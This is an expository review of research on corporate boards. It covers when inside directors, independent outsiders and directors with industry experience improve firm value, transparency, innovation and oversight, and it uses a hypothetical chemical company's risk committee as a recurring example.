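Boards often include someone besides the chief executive who knows the firm. In *Are All Inside Directors the Same?*, Masulis and Mobbs (2008) studied executives other than the chief executive who sat on their own firm's board. They call those who also held a seat on another company's board "independent inside directors", though no stock exchange would count them as independent.

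They argue that a seat on another company's board makes an executive visible to other employers, so he depends less on the chief executive for his career and can speak more freely to the outside directors. At the end of 2003, almost half of the firms had at least one inside director besides the chief executive, but only about a tenth of these insiders held such a seat.

Masulis and Mobbs estimate that replacing an ordinary inside director with one who also sits on another company's board is associated with a 1.38 percentage point increase in annual operating performance relative to the industry and a 5.8% higher market-to-book ratio. At large, diversified firms, which are harder for outsiders to understand, the difference in market-to-book was 8.1%. These insiders also added more value when someone other than the chief executive chaired the board, or when independent outsiders held a majority.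 Boards that rely less on the chief executive seem to benefit more from a second source of inside information.

Shareholders appeared to notice, since a firm's share price rose on average when one of its insiders joined the board of an unrelated company and fell when such an insider left. The departure of other insiders had no significant effect.

Talent may explain much of this. Executives who later won outside board seats were already associated with better operating performance, so other companies may have been choosing good managers. Masulis and Mobbs corrected for how firms decide whether to have insiders on the board. However, they measured performance and firm value, and did not observe what anyone told the other directors.

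Masulis and Mobbs cite a 2004 paper by Adams and colleagues that links more volatile performance to boards where the chief executive is the only insider. Adams and colleagues treat the absence of other insiders as a sign of a more powerful chief executive. Volatile results are a risk to investors, but a firm with steady results can still have a dangerous plant.

Freedom from the chief executive may not be enough at the chemical company either. If the head of operations sat on both its board and another company's, he could contradict his boss without much fear for his career, but he would still be defending the reactor he runs.

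## When do outside directors help a firm, and when do they hurt it?

An inside director may also speak up because he wants the chief executive's job. In Charu Raheja's 2005 model of the board, which Harris and Raviv (2005) summarise in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, outsiders find it too difficult to inform themselves without an insider's help. An insider there who shares what he knows improves his chances of becoming the next chief executive.

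If shareholders add insiders to such a board, the insiders compete harder and disclose more, but they also gain more say over the firm's choice of projects. Shareholders can offset that influence by adding outsiders, but a larger group of outsiders finds it harder to coordinate and needs more effort to become informed. The best mix therefore varies from firm to firm. Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005) reports Raheja's warning that the American rules could be disastrous for some types of company.

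At the chemical company, an ambitious head of research with a seat on the board would have a motive to tell the risk committee that the "interruptions" were emergency shutdowns, and also to make them sound worse than they were.

### The critical information cost

Harris and Raviv ask whether insiders or outsiders should control the board. In their model, the firm must choose a scale, s, such as the capacity of the new reactor. The best scale is a + p. Insiders learn a through their work. Outsiders can learn p, which may concern matters outside the firm, but only if they make the effort to apply their general expertise to the firm.

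- Profit: π₀ − (s − (a + p))²
- Insiders' payoff: I₀ − (s − (a + p + b))²

Here π₀ is the profit at the best scale, I₀ is the insiders' highest possible payoff, and b measures how far the scale they prefer exceeds the best one. Outsiders want the highest profit.

Suppose for now that insiders and outsiders share no information. If insiders decide, they get a right, guess p and overshoot by b, so the expected loss is b² plus the variance of p. Outsiders who have prepared get p right and guess a, so the expected loss is the variance of a. Outsiders who haven't prepared must guess both a and p. The next figures are illustrative, with b set at 2 and the variance of p at 1.

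| Expected loss of profit | Insiders decide | Informed outsiders decide | Uninformed outsiders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' knowledge matters a lot (variance of a is 9) | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Insiders' knowledge matters little (variance of a is 2) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In the full model, each side tells the other part of what it knows, and whoever controls the board may leave the decision to the other side. Control still matters, partly because it affects how hard outsiders study the firm. Insiders in control will not hand a decision to outsiders who know nothing, so outsiders must study the firm to have any influence. Outsiders in control can decide without studying it, so insider control may give outsiders a stronger reason to inform themselves. Adding more outsiders weakens that reason, because each can leave the studying to the rest.

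In Duchin and colleagues' simplified version of these models, a higher information cost for outside directors lowers the firm's value whoever controls the board, but lowers it faster when outsiders do. At one level, which they call the critical information cost, the firm is worth the same under either kind of control. Shareholders do better with outsiders in control below that level and with insiders in control above it.

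A rule that forces firms to change their boards can help only if some firms don't already have the best board. This can happen when a chief executive enjoys having insiders around him, because he will then accept outsider control only if it raises the firm's value by more than this private benefit. Some firms with low information costs will therefore have insider boards even though outsider control would raise their value. A rule that imposes outsiders on every firm should help those firms and hurt the ones whose information costs are above the critical level.

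Firms seem to take information costs into account when they choose directors, but only slightly. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011), a law professor's review of this research, reports one estimate that the share of independent directors is 2.7% lower in the quarter of firms with the highest information costs than in the quarter with the lowest. This doesn't show that boards are well chosen, because in the model even a self-interested chief executive accepts outsiders less often as information costs (C) rise.

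### How the new rules created an experiment

Duchin and colleagues got around endogeneity by using the US rules of 1999 to 2003, which forced some firms to appoint independent directors but not others.

They used the rules to construct an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. The instrument was whether a firm already complied in 2000. The main results rely on the rule that every audit committee member must be independent.

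The first stage of the method uses whether each firm already complied in 2000 to predict how much its share of independent directors would change. The second stage tests whether that predicted change, rather than the actual one, is associated with a change in performance between 2000 and 2005. Suppose a firm that already complied in 2000 appointed three outsiders in 2003 to calm investors after heavy losses. The first stage would not predict those appointments, so the losses that prompted them would not distort the estimate.

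To measure information cost, Duchin and colleagues turned to the analysts who forecast companies' earnings for investors. They used three measures:

- **Number of analysts.** The more analysts forecast a firm's earnings in a year, the more outsiders can find out about it.
- **Disagreement.** If analysts' forecasts for the same quarter are far apart, outsiders probably find the firm hard to judge.
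- **Forecast error.** This is the gap between the average forecast and the earnings that the firm then announced.

They scaled the last two by the firm's total assets and averaged them over four quarters. Then they ranked every firm on each measure and averaged its three rankings into an index from 0 (low cost) to 1 (high cost).

### What they found

The published article confirmed the prediction for all three of its measures of performance. Tung gives these estimates of the effect of a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors:

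| Measure | Quarter of firms with the lowest information cost | Quarter with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (annual profit divided by assets) | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

These are large effects. If the 10% means ten percentage points, one more independent director on a board of ten would lower a high-cost firm's value relative to its assets by almost a sixth. One seat seldom matters so much, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

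When Duchin and colleagues ignored information costs, they found no significant effect of outside directors on any measure, because gains at firms that outsiders can easily understand cancelled out losses at firms that they can't. This may explain why earlier researchers, whose work Tung reviews, found no solid evidence that independent directors add value. The lack of an average effect would also be a poor guide for any particular firm.

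The estimates don't locate the critical information cost precisely. If the effect changes linearly between the two groups, it reaches zero about a third of the way from the low-cost group to the high-cost group for Tobin's Q, about four tenths for return on assets and about six tenths for stock returns. A firm in the middle might therefore gain from an extra outside director on one measure and lose on another.

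The results held after Duchin and colleagues controlled for industry, firm size and directors' expertise, which they defined as a financial background, an academic post, or work as an executive or consultant at another corporation. Expertise had no significant effect of its own. Tung infers that outside directors matter more as monitors than as advisers, since expertise should help most with advice. Alternatively, general expertise may do little to make up for not knowing the firm.

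Tung also describes a 2009 study in which Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined the Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted what each independent director had in common with the chief executive, such as a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. They classified directors with two or more such ties as "socially dependent".

Hwang and Kim found that a majority of formally independent directors had no significant effect on the chief executive's pay. When the majority was also socially independent, total pay averaged $3.3 million less, against a sample average of $12.8 million. Boards without such a majority were also less likely to replace the chief executive. Hwang and Kim tested whether firms with these boards were more complex and needed a closer, more advisory board, but the extra pay was associated with worse results in later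 years.

Hwang and Kim count shared industry as one of the ties that weigh against a director's independence, although a director from the same industry would probably understand the firm more easily. A company that chose directors purely by social distance would tend to get people who know less about its business.

### Analysts are not directors

Tung points out that directors have much better access to a firm than analysts do, so a board may understand a firm that baffles analysts. The chemical company's committee, for example, can ask for the pilot plant's logs, which analysts don't see. How hard analysts find a firm to understand is therefore at best a rough guide to how hard its directors find it.

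Analysts' forecast errors also reflect both information asymmetry and uncertainty. If an oil company's profits fall short of every forecast because the price of oil dropped, its executives may have been as surprised as the analysts, in which case replacing outside directors with insiders would not have helped. Disagreement among analysts has the same weakness. The number of analysts covering a firm is less affected by uncertainty, but large firms attract more analysts whether or not they are easy to understand.

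Firms can also influence the measures. Tung notes that managers decide how much guidance to give analysts and may try to manage their opinions. If badly run firms give poor guidance, a high "information cost" would partly reflect bad management.

### The firms that had to change were unusual

The firms that still lacked an independent majority in 2000 had resisted a long trend. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, stress that these firms had in effect chosen their boards and probably had characteristics that led to that choice. They added controls for differences between these firms and the rest.

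Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, compared firms in a related sample by whether they already complied with the rule on board majorities in 2000. Those that did were on average larger and older, with more debt, steadier share prices and about one more director.

The study by Duchin and colleagues starts in 2000, around the peak of the boom in technology shares, and ends after the crash. If the non-compliant firms with high information costs included many young, volatile companies, their Tobin's Q would have fallen steeply by 2005 whoever sat on their boards, and the estimated effect of the new directors could reflect that fall instead. Controls for industry and size help only if they capture what made these firms different.

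In *The Trouble with Instruments*, Atanasov and Black (2021) centre their critique of such designs on this. They argue that the firms a rule affects and those it does not need to be alike before the rule is introduced, a condition they call pretreatment balance. The paper re-examines three of the apparently strongest papers of this kind, including the study by Duchin and colleagues, who responded to an earlier version in a 2015 comment that *The Trouble with Instruments* cites.

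Armstrong and colleagues list other researchers who used the same exchange rules, or a variant, to estimate effects on executive pay, credit risk and earnings management. If the firms forced to change their boards already differed from the others, all of these estimates could have the same flaw.

Armstrong and colleagues show that firms also complied in different ways. Among non-compliant firms, 308 enlarged their boards, adding about two independent directors each and losing few insiders. Another 145 shrank their boards from about ten directors to eight, on average adding one independent director and removing 1.6 insiders and 1.4 affiliated directors. At the firms that shrank their boards, a fall in performance might come from losing directors who knew the business rather than from adding directors who didn't. The average effect of "more independence" combines both changes.

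### Do firms open up when outsiders arrive?

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether firms became easier for outsiders to understand when the rules gave them more independent directors.

The sample contained up to 1,849 firms, about 30% of which lacked an independent majority in 2000. At those firms the average share of independent directors rose from 40% to 58% by 2004, while at the others it barely changed. The instrument was the smallest increase in the share of independent directors that would bring each board into compliance. A board of five with two independent directors needed one more, or 20% of its seats, and a board of twenty with eight needed three more, or 15%.

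Armstrong and colleagues measured transparency mainly through the spread between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers lose money to customers who know more than they do, and widen the spread to protect themselves. The estimated part of the spread due to this risk fell by about 6% for a typical forced increase of 18 percentage points in the proportion of independent directors. Managers also issued more earnings forecasts, and more analysts followed the firms. The quality of the firms' accounting and the number of shareholders did not change significantly.

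To check that the new board rules were responsible for the changes, the study used companies with a controlling shareholder, which were exempt from the requirement for a majority of independent directors but not from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It matched 328 of these companies with similar firms that had to comply. Among the firms that had to comply, dealers' fear of trading with better-informed customers fell more and the number of analysts covering the firm rose more. This comparison guards against the problem of unusual firms better than controls alone would, although companies with a controlling shareholder are unusual too.

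Some of the improvement in transparency came before firms complied and some after. Firms may have become more transparent in advance to attract good directors, or directors may have demanded it after they joined. Transparency also improved more at firms that added directors than at firms that removed insiders.

These results weaken the idea of a fixed critical information cost. Armstrong and colleagues found that two of the three measures Duchin and colleagues used, the number of analysts and the disagreement among them, improved or showed signs of improving after boards changed. A firm above the critical level might therefore move below it by explaining itself better. Tung cites similar evidence from India, where companies improved their accounts, apparently to get better loan terms, when foreign banks entered the local market.

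Armstrong and colleagues found that managers' forecasts became less precise after firms were forced to make their boards more independent, if those managers were well entrenched because insiders owned many shares or the chief executive had been in office when most of the independent directors joined. They found no such effect on their other measures, but the drop in precision fits the friendly-board model's prediction that a chief executive will tell a more independent board less.

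The information that improved was also public and financial. Armstrong and colleagues argue that public statements help directors because regulators, auditors and analysts check them, whereas managers are unlikely to share private information that would hurt their own interests. Public statements can therefore help directors judge earnings, but not hazards inside a plant.

### Sudden deaths and the supply of local directors

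Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) did not rely on the American rules. They studied how a company's share price changed when a director died suddenly, an event the company's performance can hardly have caused. When an independent director died, the share price fell by 0.85% on average.

The fall in a firm's share price when an independent director dies reflects what investors think the firm has lost compared with a likely replacement, not the effect of a rule that forces firms to add outsiders. The firm had chosen that director. If firms choose their boards reasonably well, their independent directors should be worth having, even if outsiders would do harm at firms that chose insiders. The fall may also reflect the director's skills or contacts, which investors would miss whether or not she was independent.

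Many directors prefer to serve near home, so a firm surrounded by other companies can recruit outsiders more easily than an isolated one. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2013) found that firms near a larger pool of potential directors had more independent boards, except among the largest companies, which can presumably recruit from anywhere. Using the size of the local pool as an instrument for independence, they found that independence raised firm value and operating performance.

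The apparent conflict with the near-zero average that Duchin and colleagues found may arise because a director who lives nearby can learn about the firm more easily. She can visit the plant on a weekday and may know people who work there, so the study may show the value of outsiders who can easily inform themselves. Firms in busy business districts may also do better for other reasons, such as a larger pool of skilled workers, and a local-supply instrument can't fully separate these from the effect of the board.

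Results from other countries differ too. In Britain, the Cadbury Report of 1992 called for listed companies to have at least three outside directors. Dahya and McConnell found in *Board Composition Corporate Performance* that firms which added directors to meet this standard improved their operating performance, in absolute terms and against their peers. In Korea, Black, Kim and Nasev (2020) compared several methods and found no convincing evidence of a change in most outcomes. They warn that simpler designs, including instruments based on a change in the rules, can produce apparent false positives.

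The wider literature does little to settle the question. In their survey *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, Atanasov and Black identified 863 empirical studies of corporate governance published between 2001 and 2011, and judged that only a small minority had convincing causal designs. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) described clean evidence on the average effect of requiring independent boards as still "limited and contested."

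There is good support in theory, and some in the data, for the claim that outside directors do better where they can inform themselves more easily. Estimates of how much better they do, and of how hard information must be to get before they start to hurt the firm, rest largely on one contested experiment.

### Profits and hazards

Almost all of these studies measure firm value or profit, and neither is a good measure of risk oversight. A risk committee that rejects a dangerous reactor lowers the company's sales and perhaps its Tobin's Q, while the accident it prevented never appears in the data. A committee that approves every reactor could easily look better over five years. Some of the losses that Duchin and colleagues found at firms that are hard for outsiders to learn about might therefore reflect caution that would have helped those firms later, though their data can't show this.

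Morikawa, an economist at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, compared listed Japanese firms, which had rapidly added outside directors, with unlisted ones. The new directors had no significant short-run effect on profitability or productivity, and did not lead firms to invest more actively or take more risks. The finding on risk concerns business risk, such as spending on new ventures, rather than the risk of an accident.

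Harris and Raviv also describe an experiment by Gillette and colleagues (2003) in which uninformed outsiders could veto projects. Insiders wanted to accept every project, including the bad ones, and the average project was bad. In theory the outsiders might have vetoed everything, but in the great majority of cases the group accepted only the good projects, so the outsiders prevented harm.

Harris and Raviv suspect that the result would disappear if the average project were good, because uninformed outsiders would then approve everything. Most of the proposals that reach the chemical company's risk committee are probably sound, and its members cannot recognise an unsound one. If the members also counted the harm an explosion would do to the nearby town, they might consider the average high-pressure reactor bad enough to veto until someone explained the "interruptions".

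## Do research-intensive firms do better with more insiders on the board?

If outside directors do worse at firms they can't easily understand, as Duchin and colleagues found, they should struggle most at firms that spend heavily on research and development (R&D). Suppose the chemical company is also developing a new catalyst. Its chemists know the same day that a batch has failed. The directors may not hear of it until their next quarterly meeting, in one line of a summary.

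At the start, the chemists are as uncertain as the directors about whether the catalyst will work. The chemists gain their advantage later, as they learn which failures were bad luck and which should have ended the project.

Outside directors have few sources of information about a company's research besides its managers. The company hides the work from its rivals, so analysts and journalists can tell the directors little about it. American accounting rules require companies to deduct most research spending from profits in the year they spend it, so the accounts show what the research has cost but not what it may be worth. Investors find research hard to value too. *Internal Governance and the Wealth Effect of R&D Expenditure Increases* cites two studies in which share prices rose when companies announced bigger research budgets, and two that found no significant reaction.

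Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The determinants of board structure*, predict that research-intensive firms will choose fewer outside directors, because they expect outsiders to face higher information costs at these firms. In support, they cite Maug (1997), who showed that a firm with a wide information gap should not invite independent directors to monitor it.

### Firm value and the share of insiders

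Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2007), in *Boards*, studied whether investors value insiders more at research-intensive firms, using the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American listed companies, from 1992 to 2001. They assumed that insiders' firm-specific knowledge matters most at firms with high research spending for their size. These firms had a higher fraction of insiders on their boards, and among them Tobin's Q rose with that fraction. They claim only "some evidence" for these results.

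They also found that Q rose with board size at complex firms (large, diversified or heavily indebted ones), and that the number of outside directors drove this. At simple firms, Q fell as boards grew. Complex firms seem to need a range of outside expertise, while research-intensive firms need people who know the research. A large, diversified chemical company with a big laboratory is both complex and research-intensive, so one result would favor more outsiders on its board and the other more insiders.

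Tobin's Q is also inflated for research-intensive firms, because accounts leave most research out of assets, the denominator of Q. If firms with more insiders have also done more research, their Q will be higher even if the insiders add nothing. Controlling for this year's research spending removes only part of the bias, because the missing assets built up over many years.

High research spending may also indicate something other than valuable inside knowledge. *Is R&D Risky?* notes that researchers have used it to measure risk-taking, long time horizons, resources and the amount of information that managers must process. The link between research spending and firm value is also fragile. Lincoln (2021), in *Returns to Research and Development?*, found that listed firms with higher research spending had a higher Q between 1998 and 2015. When he compared each firm with itself over time and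 removed changes common to all firms, the link disappeared or turned negative. Lasting differences between firms, rather than the spending itself, may have produced the original link, and they could also explain why Q rises with insiders.

### The boards that research-intensive firms choose

Linck and colleagues tested their prediction on 6,931 American firms from 1990 to 2004, leaving out banks, insurers and utilities. Most were small, with median assets of $127 million. They measured independence as the proportion of directors who were not executives, so their results concern outside directors in general.

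Linck and colleagues write in their introduction that firms with high research spending have smaller and less independent boards. In their main regression, however, research spending had no significant relation to board size, and firms that spent more on research had slightly more outsiders. A firm that spent an extra 10% of its assets on research would have an outsider share about 0.3 percentage points higher, which is much less than one seat. Linck and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their prediction.

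Linck and colleagues' other measures of how hard a firm is for outsiders to understand fit their prediction slightly better. Firms with a high market value relative to book value had fewer outside directors, but share-price volatility made no significant difference. When they combined research spending, market-to-book ratio and volatility into one measure, it was associated with fewer outside directors at medium-sized firms, but not among the smallest or largest fifth. The claim in their introduction therefore seems to rest more on growth prospects than on research.

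The two studies may conflict because Coles and colleagues sampled S&P 1500 companies, which are much larger than most of the firms that Linck and colleagues studied. Linck and colleagues also compared firms within the same industry, which would miss much of any effect if research spending varies mainly between industries, such as drugs and retailing.

Boone, Field and colleagues (2007), in *The determinants of corporate board size and composition*, tracked companies for ten years after they went public between 1988 and 1992. Boards became larger and more independent as the firms grew and diversified, and the average share of insiders fell from 38% in the year they went public to 26% ten years later. Young firms therefore tend to have many insiders whether or not they do much research. Investors often pay high prices for young firms with good prospects, so a study that does not fully separate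 the effects of research from those of youth could credit insiders with value that comes from growth.

### Do insiders bring success, or does success keep them on the board?

Endogeneity is a particular danger here because the success of a firm's research can affect both its value and who sits on its board. If a founder's catalyst works, the share price soars and nobody objects when she and her co-founders keep their seats. If it fails, investors may insist on outsiders.

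Linck and colleagues found patterns that fit this account. Firms with worse results over the previous two years had more outsiders on their boards, although the relation was only weakly significant. When the chief executive owned an extra 10% of the shares, the proportion of outsiders was about 1.4 percentage points lower. Owners may need less monitoring because they lose money from their own mistakes. Powerful owners may also pick boards that suit them, and Linck and colleagues accept that their finding fits either explanation.

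Linck and colleagues also ask why board composition would correlate with firm value at all. If every firm had already chosen the board that suited it best, researchers comparing similar firms should find no board that does better than the others. They suggest that Coles and colleagues could detect a relation because some firms had not reached their best board, perhaps because changing directors is costly. In that case, some research-intensive firms had too few insiders and would have gained from adding more. But the founder explanation would produce the same correlation, and if it is correct, adding insiders would not raise firm value.

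A better test would use firms whose boards changed for reasons unrelated to their research.

### What firms invent after their boards change

Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, used regulatory changes that led firms to adopt independent boards. They measured inventions rather than firm value. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so researchers treat citations as a rough sign of an invention's importance.

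Firms that moved to independent boards obtained more patents, made more claims in them and received more citations overall, but they also concentrated on familiar and crowded technologies. The increase came mainly from moderately cited patents, meaning incremental inventions, rather than from highly cited or uncited ones. At the chemical company, this would mean more improvements to catalysts it already sells but no increase in breakthroughs.

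These results fit the idea that outside directors favour work they can follow. An outsider may find it hard to tell an ambitious experiment that failed from a badly run one, so scientists have reason to propose projects with predictable results. But the findings do not show that independent boards are bad for research in general. The firms produced more inventions, and a shareholder might be happy to give up some ambitious projects for that.

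Like other studies based on rule changes, this one is weakened by the possibility that the firms that had to change already differed from the rest. The new directors also may not have been very independent-minded. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that firms responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by replacing insiders with outside directors who had social ties to the chief executive. Some of the change in patents might therefore come from losing insiders rather than from closer monitoring.

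Evidence from other countries concerns research spending rather than inventions. *Board reforms and innovation*, by Ahmad, Aziz and colleagues, studies reforms in 41 countries by comparing changes in research spending at firms that did and did not face a reform. Firms spent more on research after the reforms, particularly those that required independent boards or independent audit committees, and the effect was strongest in high-tech industries and the health sector. This result counts against the view that outside directors underfund research. It also fits the American findings, because a firm can spend more and still keep to familiar technology.

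### Friendly boards and patents

A chief executive might talk freely to some outside directors as well as to insiders. *Friendly Boards and Innovation* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested the friendly-board theory on American firms from 1990 to 2004. It classed a board as friendly if at least one outside director had a degree from the same institution as the chief executive, or belonged to the same non-business organisation, such as a golf club or charity. About 28% of observations met this definition.

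Firms with friendly boards averaged 29 patents a year and the others 6, but firms with friendly boards were also larger and older. After Kang and colleagues controlled for size, research spending and other characteristics, the difference shrank to about 12% more patents and 14% more citations. More ties went with more inventions:

| Outside directors with a social tie to the chief executive | Patents, compared with firms that have none | Citations, compared with firms that have none |
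|---|---|---|
| One | About 8% more | About 10% more |
| Two or more | About 19% more | About 21% more |

The difference was larger at research-intensive firms and in innovative industries. Friendly boards were also associated with a higher Tobin's Q at firms that needed more advice. A shared former employer had no significant effect, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the rivalry that work can create. The connected directors averaged about three years in the firm's industry, compared with five for other outside directors, so industry knowledge does not explain their apparent advantage.

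Talented chief executives may both run inventive firms and fill their boards with friends. To deal with this, Kang and colleagues used as an instrument the average number of social ties between chief executives and directors at other companies nearby, leaving out companies in the same industry and in innovative industries. The results were similar. However, ideas may also travel quickly in cities where business leaders know one another well, and the instrument can't rule that out.

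The study gives little support to adding insiders. The friendly directors were all outsiders, and boards with such directors had a higher percentage of outsiders than other boards did. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports a similar result for directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. Each additional one was associated with 0.19 more patents a year at a typical firm, and most of the effect came from those who were formally independent. Trust between outside directors and the chief executive might give the board some of what insiders know without adding insiders.

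Kang and colleagues admit they can't separate better advice from weaker monitoring. A chief executive who does not fear the board may feel free to try risky ideas. They think advice matters more, partly because the connected directors were more likely to sit on advisory committees than on monitoring ones, and partly because friendly boards were not associated with higher research spending. The second reason is weak, since a chief executive can choose riskier projects without spending more. Kang and colleagues kept the emphasis on advice in the version published in 2018.

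Interviews support the idea that directors give scientific advice. Kang and colleagues cite a study of four pharmaceutical companies by Klarner, Probst and Useem, in which a director described committee members suggesting new approaches to a disease and sharing their knowledge of the academic literature. The evidence is mixed on whether firms innovate more when takeover pressure is weaker. Kang and colleagues cite one study in which firms patented less after state laws protected them from takeovers, and another in which firms with their own takeover defences innovated more.

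### Inventive firms and dangerous projects

None of these studies measures accidents or any other harm. If the chemical company patents its high-pressure process, the patent counts as a success in the data even if the reactor later explodes. If the board stops the project, the data show one fewer invention. A board that lets researchers explore may therefore score well partly because it rarely stops them.

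Firm value is also a flawed measure of how well a board oversees risk, because it can rise with risk. Kraft, Schwartz and Weiss (2013) found in *Growth Options and Firm Valuation* that Tobin's Q rises with a firm's volatility, mainly among firms that do research. One likely reason is that shareholders can gain from projects with a wide range of outcomes, since they can abandon a failure and lose only what they put in, while a success may pay many times its cost. People who live near the firm have no such reason to favor risky projects.

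Balsmeier and colleagues found a shift towards familiar technology, which might make the town safer because engineers usually know more about the hazards of a process that many firms already use. But outside directors who prefer familiar technology may also reject a new process that is safer than the old one.

It may matter little for patents whether friendly boards help through advice or weaker monitoring. But it could decide whether the reactor starts, because weaker monitoring would also make a board more likely to allow it.

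## Can independent directors with industry experience supply both?

A company that wants directors who understand its work, but does not want more insiders, could recruit people who have worked elsewhere in its industry. Britain's 2009 Walker Review of bank governance preferred such experience to formal independence. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2012), in *Industry Expertise on Corporate Boards*, cite a 2011 survey of S&P 500 firms in which 40% of respondents wanted industry expertise in new directors, second only to financial expertise at 42%. They also quote McKinsey consultants, who suggested that a board of a dozen should include at least three or four people who know the company's core business deeply.

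Suppose the chemical company's risk committee includes a retired executive who ran plants for a rival. He would distrust the word "interruptions", because in his experience a reactor stops when a safety system trips or an operator shuts it down. He would ask what had stopped this one, how long the restart took and who had investigated. The supermarket finance chief could have asked the same questions but had no reason to think of them.

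The retired executive would still depend on the head of operations for answers. He could judge whether an answer was plausible, but he would not know that the engineers still disagreed about the cause, or which of them to call. Industry knowledge makes information about the firm easier for him to get and interpret, but it does not give him firm-specific knowledge. In the friendly-board model, this corresponds to a higher chance that the board will learn the facts without the chief executive's help.

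### Misreported accounts

An industry expert may also be too close to management. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) contrasts an "expert monitor", who understands the business well enough to question it, with a "compromised monitor", who shares friends with the executives and sympathises with their difficulties.

They tested the two ideas on S&P 500 firms from 2000 to 2007, leaving out financial firms and utilities. An independent director counted as an industry expert if he or she had been a director or executive at another firm in the same industry. About a quarter of independent directors qualified, or roughly two on a typical board. The industry categories are very broad. The one for chemicals also covers drugs, paint and cosmetics, so a former perfume executive would count as an industry expert at a company that runs high-pressure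 reactors. Such a loose measure would tend to hide an effect of real expertise.

Wang and colleagues first examined accruals, the part of reported profit not yet received in cash. Accruals that a firm's business doesn't explain are a rough sign that managers have manipulated profits. When industry experts made up 40% of the audit committee's independent members rather than none, these abnormal accruals were smaller by about a quarter of the sample average. The chance that a firm had intentionally misreported results it later had to restate was also 1.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 8.4%.

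The restatements are failures of oversight, so they are more direct evidence about risk than firm value is. But they concern accounts, and the finding may not apply to plants. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between industry experts and "real" earnings management, in which managers change what the firm does, for example by cutting spending, to report a better profit. They suggest that audit committees care less about this because it breaks no accounting rule. A plant manager at the chemical company who postponed maintenance to meet a profit target would be managing earnings in this way.

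The accruals result holds when each firm is compared with itself over time. A second test uses an instrument, the number of nearby companies in the same broad industry that were not direct competitors, since such companies supply local director candidates. The instrument predicts the share of experts only weakly, and its estimate is about five times as large as the original, which often happens with weak instruments, so the comparison within firms is better evidence.

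### Pay, dismissals and takeovers

Industry experts do not seem to be generous to chief executives. Wang and colleagues estimate that replacing one non-expert with an expert on a four-person compensation committee is associated with about 6% less pay for the chief executive. This counts against the view that industry experts are compromised monitors, at least where directors can compare the firm's pay with its competitors'.

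The evidence on dismissals is much weaker. Wang and colleagues report that poor profits predicted the chief executive's dismissal only at firms with an above-average share of experts. But they had only 70 dismissals, and the estimated effect was almost the same in both groups of firms (−2.08 and −1.88). The estimate narrowly reached the weakest conventional level of significance in one group and narrowly missed it in the other, which is not evidence that the groups differ.

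Faleye and colleagues, who studied 1,528 firms from 2000 to 2009, found the opposite. Boards with industry experts were less likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor results. They also paid chief executives more in stock options and less in cash. Faleye and colleagues argue that these boards tolerate short-term failure to encourage invention, and the firms did spend more on research and obtain more patents and citations. But directors who sympathised with the chief executive would also dismiss him less often. Dismissal rates don't distinguish between forgiving a failed catalyst, which may be good oversight, and forgiving a concealed shutdown, which is not.

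The two studies also disagree on takeovers. Faleye and colleagues found that industry experts made no difference. Wang and colleagues found that directors' experience in the target company's industry improved shareholders' returns when a firm bought a company outside its own industry. They accept that better advice, and not only better monitoring, could explain this.

### Firm value

Most of the other evidence concerns firm value rather than risk. Faleye and colleagues report that firms with an industry expert among their independent directors were worth 4.6% more. In *Board Industry Experience, Firm Value, and Investment Behavior*, Drobetz, von Meyerinck and colleagues studied the outside directors of S&P 1500 industrial firms from 2000 to 2010. They ignored any earlier job a director had held at the firm, so their measure captures knowledge of the industry without knowledge of the firm.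 They estimate that a firm with eight outside directors would have a Tobin's Q about 0.05 higher, or 2.6% of the average, if one more of them had industry experience. Experience as a chief executive in the industry had the strongest link with value.

Highly valued firms may find it easier to attract experts, so Drobetz and colleagues examined share prices after the deaths of 215 directors, who together held 300 board seats. Prices did 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points worse when the director had industry experience. Among the 83 sudden deaths, the gap was slightly larger but at best weakly significant.

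Investors also seem to welcome directors who know the industry. In *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?*, von Meyerinck, Oesch and Schmid studied 385 appointments of outside directors to S&P 500 boards and found higher share-price returns when the new director had industry experience. In the published version, they concede that they can't rule out that the result is due to how directors and firms choose each other. Kieback, Thomsen and Watrin (2022) studied appointments of financial experts and found a positive reaction to those who also knew the industry, though it depended on whether the firm was hard for others to monitor.

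American antitrust law prevents firms from sharing directors with their direct competitors, so some firms recruit directors from their suppliers' or customers' industries instead. Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014), in *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*, found that these directors raised Tobin's Q and return on assets, with substantially larger gains at firms with worse information problems. The benefit may come largely from advice. *Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* reports that managers' forecasts were more accurate at firms with more of these directors, even where the directors were unlikely to be acting as monitors.

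### When experience helps less

Experience may be most useful where firms in an industry resemble one another. Wang and colleagues found that experts significantly reduced abnormal accruals in industries whose share prices move together, but not in more varied industries. Experts also significantly reduced them at firms with volatile share prices, which the researchers treat as harder for outsiders to understand, but not at steadier firms. In each comparison, the significant effect was more than twice as large as the other. But the estimates are imprecise enough that chance could account for either gap, so they don't show that the benefit disappears in varied industries or at steadier firms.

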